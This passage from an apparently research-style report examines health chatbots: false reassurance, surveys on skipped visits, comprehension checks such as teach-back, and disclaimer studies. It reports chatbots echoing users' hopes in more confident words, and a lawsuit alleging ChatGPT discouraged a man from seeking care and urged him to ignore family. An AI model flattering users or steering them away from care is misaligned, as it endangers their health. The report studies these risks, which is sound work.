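A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors and relied on the AI more. That suggests experience gives some protection, but the dermatology doctors in the CORA study still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

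Xu and colleagues call lay people "deferential" if they misjudged both of the photographs that the program got wrong. Without advice, this group was 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the definition itself would produce part of the gap, because people who are bad at judging moles are more likely to get any two photographs wrong, with or without advice.

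Showing people the AI's answer before they make up their own minds may also increase deference. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu says this happened among both lay people and doctors. In the early version of the paper, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference could have been due to chance. The order made no difference to final accuracy.

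### How reassurance becomes convincing

Of the possible causes of false reassurance, fluent wording has the best experimental support. People have to interpret a heatmap themselves, while a written explanation connects what they see to a conclusion. Xu says fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct." When the program was right, GPT-4V's explanations persuaded people more than heatmaps or similar pictures did, and this advantage was especially clear when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor.

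An explanation can also change what people think they see. GPT-4V supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma for a harmless but unusual mole by pointing out that its two halves didn't match. A reassuring answer could have the same effect. If a chatbot tells the office worker that blood from haemorrhoids is usually bright red, the worker may remember the blood as brighter than it was.

Leading questions can also produce false reassurance. Some Oxford participants asked whether stress could be the cause of their symptoms. The accurate answer is nearly always yes, because stress can cause headaches, stomach pain, tiredness and much else. But these users wanted to know whether stress was the likely cause and whether anything else needed ruling out. A chatbot that answers only the literal question can falsely reassure them without saying anything untrue.

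The wording of a question may also show what the user hopes to hear. Chatbots sometimes judge a problem as less urgent when the user plays it down, so they can repeat a worried person's hopes back to them in more confident words. That person may then treat the reply as a second opinion, although it is based only on what they typed. The experiments by Shekar and Xu couldn't test this or the effect of leading questions, because participants read ready-made answers instead of asking their own questions.

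Even a chatbot that reassured everybody would usually be right, and earlier correct answers can make a later wrong one easier to believe. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Good experiences may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to try it.

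One wrong answer may not undo that trust, even when people have a chance to notice the error. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) describes an experiment in which 156 people saw advice from a skin-diagnosis program that included a deliberate mistake. The researchers expected confidence in the program to drop substantially, but found no significant fall.

### How many people skip a doctor's visit

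Surveys can show whether people think a chatbot changed their decision to seek care. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a West Health and Gallup survey from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said the advice had led them to skip a visit. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the question's wording, which refers to a provider "you otherwise would have seen." This wording makes the question more useful than one only about whether people saw a doctor.

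The headline estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a visit is harder to accept, because 14% of the survey's estimated 66 million users is only about 9 million. Reaching 14 million would require 100 million recent users. The article doesn't explain the difference. The skipped-visit question may have gone to a broader group, since 2,407 people answered it, more than 40% of the whole sample.

King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership of London hospitals and King's College London, and its collaborators found a similar pattern in a British survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026. Of those surveyed, 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Among those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against professional care because of a chatbot's response. The American question covered only the past 30 days, so the two surveys don't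 show whether British users are more easily deterred from seeking care than Americans.

Some of these people were probably right to stay at home. In the British survey, 39% of people who had asked a chatbot for health advice said they did so partly because they weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a GP. Neither survey can show which decisions were sensible and which were dangerous, and nor can KFF's poll.

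People also don't need to trust a chatbot completely to act on its advice. Only 4% of recent users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it. Users' satisfaction doesn't reliably reveal bad advice either. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and someone whose cancer symptoms a chatbot had just wrongly attributed to a harmless cause might well be satisfied too.

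PBS reported that the findings suggest AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, because most adults still consult professionals. This eases the concern that chatbots are replacing doctors altogether, but it is little evidence of what people do about individual symptoms. A person can see a doctor about a sore knee in March and then not mention rectal bleeding in June because a chatbot reassured them.

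### Cases of harm

The most detailed public account of delayed care comes from a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed in July 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suit, Winters nearly died after months of inaccurate medical advice from GPT-4o.

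Winters asked about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot at first told him to see a doctor, but the suit alleges that it later dropped this advice and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that the chatbot called his symptoms "not something dangerous" and told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." It allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only if he had eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). In July 2025 he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism.

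The suit describes two harms. Winters says he had symptoms of the embolism for six weeks before he got treatment, which would be false reassurance. But according to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly said that lying still in the recliner had caused the clot. If so, the chatbot's advice helped cause the emergency as well as delaying treatment, and the early dizziness may have had another cause.

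These are a plaintiff's allegations in a court case, and the excerpts the plaintiff's lawyers chose may not be typical of months of conversation. If the allegations are accurate, most of the tests of urgency described earlier would have missed the problem, because they usually stop after one reply and this chatbot's early advice was to see a doctor.

In another case, the user had no symptoms to begin with. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots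 in October 2026, none repeated the error.

Individual cases show that such harm can happen, but not how often. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on false or misleading health content from AI and found very little that linked this content to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. This gap in the research doesn't show that harm is rare. Someone who delays care for six months because of a wrong answer about bleeding may never mention the chatbot to a doctor, who may not ask about it.

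### Needless visits, anxiety and earlier care

A chatbot can also frighten people or send them to a doctor unnecessarily. The results of Shekar and colleagues' study don't support the claim, in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, that people who read low-accuracy AI answers would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention." Participants were not significantly more likely to say they would seek care after those answers than after doctors' answers, and the researchers didn't establish which of the imagined patients needed care. In the melanoma experiment, advice made people less likely to mistake a harmless mole for cancer, which could prevent some needless visits.

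Evidence about anxiety is also limited. In the British survey, a quarter of people aged 18 to 24 who had used AI for health advice said it had been bad for their mental health, but more people in that age group reported good effects than bad. The published summary doesn't separate people who had frightened themselves by looking up symptoms from those who had used a chatbot for therapy.

Chatbots may also help some people get care sooner. Raynes and Maese report that 22% of Americans who had used AI for health information said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said it had made them more confident when talking to a doctor or other provider. Nobody checked these reports against medical records, and people who notice a problem earlier don't necessarily get treated earlier. Well-documented cases of benefit are harder to find than cases of harm, perhaps partly because people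 who get good advice have no reason to file the kind of lawsuit that documents some cases of harm.

Comparing the 14% who skipped a visit with the 22% who found a problem early doesn't show that chatbots do more good than harm. The first figure covers only 30 days, while the second has no time limit. One early cancer diagnosis, or one missed cancer, could also matter more than dozens of skipped appointments for colds.

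### Intentions, memories and actual visits

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what people imagine or remember. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient and say what they would do. Participants in the melanoma experiment made real judgments, but about strangers' skin and with nothing at stake. The surveys asked about real visits, but people who say they would otherwise have seen a doctor are guessing. The British figures on rectal bleeding showed that many people with worrying symptoms stayed away from doctors before chatbots existed.

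Studies that follow patients over time are rare and small. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks, then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to weigh medical decisions, prepare for conversations with doctors, understand medical terms and find emotional support. Some came to see the chatbot as a companion throughout their care, which could make its advice harder to dismiss than a web page's.

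The study can't show whether chatbots delay a first appointment, because its participants were already patients and the researchers had reminded them at the start that a chatbot is no replacement for professional care. Wang and colleagues list long-term use among the main gaps in research on health chatbots.

Medical records could fill part of this gap. With users' permission, a chatbot company could link conversations about red-flag symptoms to later appointments, tests and diagnoses, much as the Danish researchers followed up their survey. Researchers would also need a comparison group to find out whether the chatbot had caused any delay. For example, they could randomly give some users a version that urged them more strongly to get examined.

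## Quizzes and other checks of understanding

Someone who misreads a chatbot's advice usually gets no sign of the mistake. In the Oxford trial, chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition that users left out of their answers. A *comprehension check* tests whether the user understood the advice, through a quiz or a request to restate it, ideally while the user can still correct a mistake. It may also help people remember the advice. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a review of research on how people learn, describes findings that people remember material better in the long term when they are tested on it than when they just reread it.

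Asking "Does that make sense?" is a weak check, because people misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, found a gap between how well people thought they understood a consent process and how well they actually understood it. Doctors also misjudge what their patients understand. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could correctly recall it.

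A chatbot could check the office worker's understanding with any of these questions:

| Type of check | Example | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on facts | "True or false: bowel cancer can cause bleeding." | The worker knows a fact about the disease |
| Request to restate the advice | "Could you tell me in your own words what I suggested about the bleeding?" | The worker understood the advice |
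| Question about plans | "What will you do about the bleeding, and when?" | The worker intends to act on it |

### A quiz that teaches design

The idea of using quizzes in health chatbots comes partly from outside medicine. *DesignQuizzer* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that teaches beginners to judge the look of websites and apps. The chatbot shows a design and a Reddit comment with one word missing, and the user picks the word from three options. A hint button shows more of the comment. After the user answers, a "Why" button shows a summary of the criticism, with suggestions and reasons.

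In the researchers' first experiment, 24 students spent 25 minutes using DesignQuizzer and 25 minutes reading the same forum. After each, they criticised a design they hadn't seen before, naming an average of 3.38 design principles after using DesignQuizzer and 2.29 after reading the forum. They also found the chatbot more engaging, and 16 said the quiz format made them think actively.

The second experiment randomly assigned 28 other students to one tool or the other. DesignQuizzer's users again named more principles (4.14 compared with 3.29), but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Both groups got better at choosing colours and typography for a travel web page. DesignQuizzer's users improved significantly more on one of three criteria, how purposefully they used colour and type.

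Even the first result can't be credited to the quiz alone. DesignQuizzer also filtered out irrelevant comments and summarised the rest, whereas 15 of the 24 students complained that much of what they read on Reddit was unrelated to what they wanted to learn.

Peng later worked on CanAnswer. Its developers dropped the idea of a quiz after survey respondents rated it poorly. Yuan and colleagues also reasoned that people looking up health information are more used to asking questions than answering them.

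### Quizzing people on medical instructions

*PaniniQA* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested a chatbot that quizzes readers on hospital discharge instructions, the written summary and advice that patients take home. The chatbot asks open questions and can correct the answers. Thirty people without medical training each read five sets of invented instructions, with a different version of the chatbot or none at all. They then filled in blanks in the instructions from memory.

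| Who wrote the questions | Did the chatbot respond to answers? | Blanks filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student | Yes | 92.7% |
| Medical student | No | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5, guided by software that picked out important medical facts | Yes | 88.3% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | Yes | 74.1% |

People remembered less when they read the instructions without any questions. When they answered the student's questions, feedback raised their scores by about 12 percentage points, but the choice of questions mattered at least as much. GPT-3.5 alone often generated questions about things the instructions didn't cover, such as how a heart procedure works. People did worse with its questions and feedback than with the student's questions and no feedback.

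The feedback was also unreliable. A medical student judged 86.4% of the chatbot's responses to be correct, and the chatbot sometimes told people that a correct answer was wrong or only partly right. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but even an occasional one could confuse someone who had understood that they needed a test.

The experiment measured recall within a single session, and its participants had university degrees and were not the patients in the instructions. Some questions covered practical matters, such as how often to take a medicine or when the next appointment was. Someone who correctly recalls an appointment may still miss it.

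### Asking people to restate advice

In a method called *teach-back*, clinicians ask patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the clinician explains again and repeats the check. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) emphasise in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* that the purpose is to find out how clearly the clinician explained, not to grade the patient.

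Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back and judged it effective in 19. The studies measured very different things:

| Participants | Randomised? | What the researchers measured | Result with teach-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 emergency department patients with low health literacy | Yes | Understanding | Better understanding of medicines, self-care and follow-up |
| 209 emergency department patients | No | Recall | 82.1% of instructions, compared with 70.0% |
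| 171 people with type 2 diabetes | No | Recall | Better at first, but no better after two weeks |
| 83 people with type 2 diabetes | Yes | Knowledge, and keeping to diet and medicines | Better at six weeks |
| 469 people with heart failure | No | Understanding and readmission to hospital | Better understanding, and 12% fewer readmissions |

Only four of the 20 studies were high quality, and seven were weak. In the heart failure study, other changes at the hospital may have reduced readmissions.

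Şenol and colleagues reviewed only randomised trials of teach-back with parents and other carers of children, and found nine, with 1,299 participants. The evidence was strongest for giving the right dose of medicine, which a parent can demonstrate in front of a nurse, and weaker for other outcomes. Several programmes also gave parents aids such as picture instructions or a standard syringe, so the trials can't isolate the effect of teach-back.

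Booking an appointment is harder to check, because it happens after the conversation ends. The closest parallel to a chatbot's advice comes from an Australian telephone helpline for pregnancy and parenting. In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, Morony, Weir and colleagues (2018) trained 15 nurses in teach-back, in two groups at different times, and surveyed 637 callers about a week after their call. Callers whose nurse had been trained were slightly more likely to say they had enough information, but ratings were rising week by week anyway. Once the researchers accounted for that rise, teach-back had no clear effect.

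Training nurses in teach-back also did not clearly affect what callers did. Among callers referred to another service, 65.5% of those who spoke to a trained nurse said they had contacted it, compared with 62.9% of those who spoke to a nurse without the training. Only 297 people answered this question, so the trial could have missed a useful effect. The nurses also seem to have skipped teach-back in about 30% of the calls where they could have used it.

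Callers who often needed help reading medical information may have benefited more. Among these callers, 76.7% of those whose nurse had learned teach-back felt fully confident about managing the problem after the call, compared with 53.7% of those whose nurse had not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet the teach-back group was, if anything, less likely to contact the recommended service (16 of 25 people, compared with 29 of 40). The numbers are too small to suggest that teach-back discouraged anyone, but they are a reason not to treat confidence as a sign that someone will act.

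Talevski and colleagues' table lists this trial as a success, but it omits the main result and reports the gains among callers with low health literacy as if they applied to all callers. Their count of 19 effective studies out of 20 is therefore probably too high.

### Teach-back by chatbot

A chatbot could use teach-back at any hour and repeat it without delaying other patients, but there is little evidence of how well this works. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) proposes software that scores patients' explanations, but the evidence for the proposal is indirect and comes from outside dentistry. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests language models instructed to explain discharge notes and make sure the patient understands and feels ready to go home. Its patients are simulated, and simulated patients did much better than real ones in the Oxford trial.

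Studies of chatbots with real patients often measure something other than understanding. *Development and Usability Assessment of a Health Education Conversational Agent* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built for a stomach cancer ward in Shanghai where some nurses already used teach-back. Patients rated its usability 91.9 out of 100 on average, although experts had judged only 31 of 38 answers accurate in the last round of testing. The researchers didn't test what patients had understood.

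### Asking what the user will do

A chatbot that prepares people for genetic testing comes close to asking what they plan to do. *Patient Interactions With an Automated Conversational Agent Delivering Pretest Genetics Education* (Chavez-Yenter, Kimball and colleagues, 2021) describes offering it to 91 people whose family history made them eligible for a test of inherited cancer risk. After a scripted explanation, the chatbot asked whether they wanted to go ahead with the test. Of the 30 who finished, 21 said yes, nine were unsure and none said no. An assistant then contacted them to answer questions and arrange the test.

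The question identified people who needed more help. Those who were unsure had spent about four minutes longer in the chat and asked far more questions of their own. But the study had no comparison group, and it reports what people wanted to do but not how many were tested. Only 36 of the 91 people started the chat, so those who answered may have been more interested in testing than those who never started.

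### How someone could pass a quiz and still not get examined

Suppose the office worker, who is 50, tells a chatbot about both the bloating and the unexplained blood. The chatbot explains that diet could cause the bloating but that the bleeding calls for a stool test called a FIT, then gives a three-question quiz. The worker correctly answers that bowel cancer becomes more common with age, that it can run in families and that a FIT looks for traces of blood. The chatbot congratulates the worker, who then eats less bread but doesn't arrange the test. The quiz didn't ask what the worker should do about the bleeding.

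All three answers are about bowel cancer in general, so the worker may know them and still think, "But mine is probably haemorrhoids, and I feel fine." CanAnswer's knowledge test had the same limitation.

In a better check, the chatbot would name the worker's own symptom and ask for a plan: "I want to make sure I explained this clearly. You're 50 and have noticed blood that nobody has explained. What are you going to do about it, and when?" The answer would help the chatbot choose what to say next.

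| The worker's answer | Likely problem | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Cut out bread and see if it helps." | Took the explanation of the bloating to cover the bleeding too | Explain that the bleeding needs a test even if the bloating improves, then ask again |
| "I should probably get it looked at sometime." | Understands the advice but has no plan | Help find the surgery's number and ask which day the worker will call |
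| "I'd rather not. It's embarrassing." | Understands the advice but doesn't want to follow it | Say that the first step is usually a stool sample, and offer wording for the request |
| "I'll ring the surgery tomorrow and ask about a stool test." | None apparent | Say which changes would make it more urgent, then stop |

The first three people would get the same quiz score if they knew the same facts, though only the first has misunderstood the advice. Even the last answer only states an intention, and the worker could still forget to ring. The check also works only if the worker has mentioned the blood.

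### When the advice itself is wrong

A comprehension check compares what the user understood with what the chatbot advised, so it can't detect wrong advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells the worker that the blood must come from haemorrhoids and needs no test, the worker can repeat this and pass. Recalling the answer might even strengthen the worker's memory of the mistake. Checks are therefore better suited to helping people who miss good advice than to preventing over-reliance.

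A non-exhaustive search in early December 2026 found no trial of whether quizzes reduce over-reliance on a chatbot's symptom advice. DesignQuizzer and PaniniQA were both tested on the assumption that the material was worth learning.

A check aimed at over-reliance would have to start before the chatbot gives advice. The chatbot could ask what the user already plans to do, then ask again at the end. If someone who meant to call a doctor no longer does, it could ask about anything it hadn't covered and suggest keeping the original plan unless there is a good reason to drop it. This would still fail if the chatbot repeated its mistake, but it would draw attention to the change of plan that could do the most harm.

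### Why people may not want to be tested

Someone who has just found blood after using the toilet wants to know whether it is serious. A quiz makes that person work at a bad moment and may feel like an exam. Even among DesignQuizzer's users, who had volunteered to learn about design, three of the 24 students in the first experiment said they got bored, and one called the questions "monotonous".

Wording can make a check feel less like an exam. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, recommends that clinicians begin with a statement focused on clear communication between them and the patient, which may reduce stigma. The check for the office worker starts that way. Answering one question about plans also takes less effort than answering several about facts.

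But people can close the chat instead of answering, and those who do may be the ones who most need the check. If a company reported only the answers it received, its users would seem to understand more than they did. Researchers would need to count everyone who saw the question, including those who left without answering.

Some people don't need a check of understanding. In the training on the Australian helpline, nurses discussed callers who had already decided to take a child to the doctor and only wanted confirmation, so asking them to repeat the advice would have been pointless. The trial excluded distressed callers and calls under four minutes, so it provides little evidence about frightened people or very short conversations.

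## Disclaimers, warnings and prompts to see a doctor

A chatbot can also put safety messages in its replies, which asks less of the user than a quiz does. Chatbots often run several kinds of message together in one closing paragraph, but they do different jobs:

| Message | Example for the office worker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I'm an AI, and this isn't medical advice." | Reminds users of the chatbot's limits, whatever they asked |
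| Red-flag warning | "At 50, unexplained bleeding needs a test." | Responds to a symptom the user has mentioned |
| Safety-netting | "If you start bleeding heavily, go to the emergency department." | Tells the user what to watch for and what to do then |
| Help with the next step | "Here's a short summary to read to the surgery." | Makes it easier to get care |

A developer can automatically add a general disclaimer to every answer. But the same disclaimer appears whether the user asks about a hangover or rectal bleeding, so it can't help anyone tell which problem needs a doctor. A red-flag warning can, if the user mentions the symptom and the software recognises it, which doesn't always happen. For example, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed to appear for a suicidal patient when the message also included normal blood results.

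Safety-netting can mislead if it replaces advice to get examined. "See a doctor if it persists" is reasonable for a few days of bloating after a change of diet. The same advice would falsely reassure the office worker, who already needs a test for the bleeding, even if it stops.

### How often chatbots add disclaimers

The most widely quoted count of disclaimers in chatbots' medical answers comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and put each one to 17 language models three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model released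 in 2022 to 12.4% for those released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released. The 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. The decline still looks real, because it also appears among OpenAI's models, where the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Across all the models, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) than in answers about managing symptoms (14.1%).

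Sharma and colleagues' count leaves out the fixed notices, such as "AI can make mistakes", that some companies' apps show below the conversation, because the researchers connected to the models directly instead of through the apps. It also leaves out advice to consult a doctor, which matters more for safety than a statement about what the model is.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues report giving four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. They ran the test in July 2025 and sorted the 908 answers by the strongest message in each: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or worsen, unconditional advice to see one, or urgent advice to see one. About 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, at least under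 certain conditions.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 were in both studies. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first, but in the second, 89% of its answers told the patient plainly or urgently to see a doctor. The studies used different questions, but their results are compatible, because a model can stop saying it is unqualified and still send people to a doctor. The fall in disclaimers to 0.97% is therefore poor evidence that chatbots have stopped recommending medical care.

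Later counts vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers to questions involving an image. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Using a similar definition, Sharma and colleagues had earlier found rates as low as 1–2% for late-2024 OpenAI models shown chest X-rays. No single percentage describes what users see, because the rate may depend on the wording of the question, the version of the model and how researchers connect to it.

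A disclaimer isn't a reliable sign that an answer is risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer to a case and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

### Whether disclaimers change what people do

The best evidence that a disclaimer can change people's plans predates today's chatbots. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people read questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants. Each assistant gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful for the patient described, such as suggesting aspirin to someone on a blood thinner. Half the time, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to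 medical advice from a doctor."

Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). They said they would follow the harmful advice in 42% of all 128 trials, but the researchers don't report how much the disclaimer reduced that share.

The assistants also repeated each question, either correctly or in garbled form. People chose to follow the harmful advice in 33 trials after a correct repetition and in 21 after a garbled one. A chatbot that appears to understand the question may be more convincing even when its answer is wrong.

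Results for disclaimers were less encouraging in a newer survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the replies had a disclaimer. Between 50.4% and 88.7% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after reading those seven, and about 88% said so for two of the replies without a disclaimer.

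People seem to have reacted mainly to the advice itself. The 88.7% figure was for a reply that called heartburn "never dangerous", which most participants recognised as inaccurate, and the 50.4% figure was for accurate advice about a rash. The survey didn't vary accuracy and disclaimers independently, and the disclaimers differed in wording, so it can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. It does suggest that people are often cautious without a disclaimer when advice looks wrong, but false reassurance that looks right is more dangerous.

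Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller explanation works better than the usual one-line notice. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that notice alone or a series of cards, each of which named a risk of chatbots, gave an example of a bad health answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations.

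The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards also didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Lower trust isn't necessarily safer, because a distrustful user may ignore good advice to get tested as well as bad advice to stay at home. The experiment didn't measure whether people could tell good advice from bad.

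The one-line notice was the comparison in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the notice itself has any effect. The participants had also just spent several minutes rating cards about the dangers of AI, which few users would do before asking a chatbot about bloating.

### Whether cautious wording sounds cautious

A chatbot can also express doubt within the answer itself, with words such as "probably" or "may". Denecke and Gabarron's survey suggests that many readers miss this. For accurate replies, participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded at an average of 5.39 out of 7 when the wording was meant to be confident and 5.33 when it was meant to be tentative. One tentative but inaccurate reply told someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 35.7% of participants thought this was accurate. The "probably" did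 little to protect them and arguably made the reassurance sound more considered.

Showing how certain the software is about an answer has problems too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with medical questions, some participants found the measure of certainty hard to use because they didn't understand how the software had worked it out. Others simply trusted the AI. Many checked the answers whether or not the screen showed any uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The prominent links and search tools may also have encouraged them to check.

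A percentage is of little use to the office worker, who would still need the test even if the chatbot gave a 97% chance that the bleeding is harmless. It would be more useful for the chatbot to explain that the cause is probably minor but that only an examination can confirm it.

### CanAnswer's disclaimer and its reviewers' worry

Before adding patients' posts from the social network RED to CanAnswer, the researchers removed advertisements and put a disclaimer on every post. The disclaimer describes the content as "for reference only" and not scientifically verified, and advises anyone with a health issue to consult a medical professional promptly. The text is the same whether the post is about diet or blood in the stool.

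Yuan and colleagues also interviewed a dentist with over 30 years' experience and five medical students about CanAnswer. Some worried about what would happen if its content contradicted medical guidelines, and stressed that it must not dissuade people from seeking professional help. Even a true story about bleeding that turned out to be haemorrhoids could dissuade someone with bleeding from seeing a doctor.

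Two proposals followed:

- **Stories of timely diagnosis.** The interviewees suggested showing posts by patients who had benefited from early diagnosis and treatment. Four also recommended posts about patients' experiences of medical care, and two of them singled out a detailed account of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.
- **Role-play.** Yuan and colleagues suggested asking the user to persuade someone else to have an examination such as a colonoscopy. People who argue for a test may talk themselves into having one.

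The researchers tested neither proposal. Stories could make an unfamiliar examination less frightening, but choosing only encouraging ones would be misleading. Among the interviewees, the dentist thought success stories would keep people's spirits up, while one of the students warned that filtering out bad outcomes could hide important truths. Role-play takes more effort than a quiz, and someone who has just found blood may have no patience for it. It would also need a different script for the office worker, because the first step in England is usually a stool sample, not a colonoscopy.

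### When users want a chatbot to send them to a doctor

*Exploring young adult cancer survivors' perspectives on generative AI chatbots* (Kantabanlang, Kanzawa-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans aged 18 to 39 who had finished cancer treatment within the previous two years. They wanted a chatbot to help them judge how serious a symptom was, point out red flags and suggest when to contact a doctor. One participant feared it would exaggerate or minimise what they described.

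Many liked the idea that a chatbot could alert their medical team, but strongly preferred to control when it did so and what it shared. They felt that automatic alerts threatened their independence and could lead to treatment they didn't want. These people already had cancer doctors, but someone with no regular doctor, or with a first symptom and no diagnosis, might want more help than an alert could give.

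Help with the next step could also make the conversation more useful to the doctor. *Generative AI use before medical visits* describes a Polish survey conducted through social media, which included 880 people who had used AI for health. Of these, 68.9% had used it to judge whether they needed a visit and 59.2% to prepare for one. Among the 519 who had used it before a visit, 82.5% answered "No" to a question about disclosing this, and a doctor who doesn't know about the chat can't correct what the patient took from it. However, the survey didn't confirm that every visit took place.

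A short summary that the user can read out or hand over would make disclosure easier. PreA's reports helped patients who were already seeing a specialist, but that doesn't show a summary would persuade the office worker to make an appointment.

### The cost of warning everyone

People may stop noticing the advice to "see a doctor" if it appears in every answer. Some of the people Bickmore and colleagues interviewed said they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. One called it "stating the obvious", and another thought it was there to protect the company. They were predicting their reactions after a single session, but the researchers cite other work in which people paid less attention to warnings on products they knew well.

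Frequent referrals also send healthy people to clinics, as the over-triage rates in tests of urgency suggest. Reis and colleagues found that three of their four models mostly gave plain advice to see a doctor even for low-urgency questions, which made up a third of all questions. The researchers warn that this could add to the overuse of health services.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have used urgent warnings much more freely than GPT-4o. Only 40 of the 227 questions were highly urgent. Claude Sonnet 4 urgently referred 87 patients, nine of them with low-urgency problems. GPT-4o urgently referred 23, two of them with low-urgency problems, so it gave no urgent referral for at least 19 of the 40 highly urgent questions. Some of those patients may have needed only a prompt appointment. The classifications also came from GPT-4o, which agreed moderately with doctors.

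Whether it is better to warn everyone depends on how many people follow the warnings. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot advised 221 of 1,000 people to see a doctor, including 27 of the 30 with cancer. Suppose a second chatbot warns all 1,000, and half of them act on the warning. Doctors then examine 15 people with cancer and 485 without. If 60% of those warned by the first chatbot act on its advice, doctors examine about 16 people with cancer and 116 without.

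The selective chatbot gets more cancers examined if people follow its warnings at least 12% more often than those of the chatbot that warns everyone, because 30 ÷ 27 is about 1.11. This assumes that people with and without cancer are equally likely to act. If people follow both chatbots' warnings equally often, warning everyone gets more cancers examined but also leads to many more needless visits. The experiments on disclaimers didn't measure how often people follow warnings over months of use, so it is unknown how the two chatbots would compare in practice.

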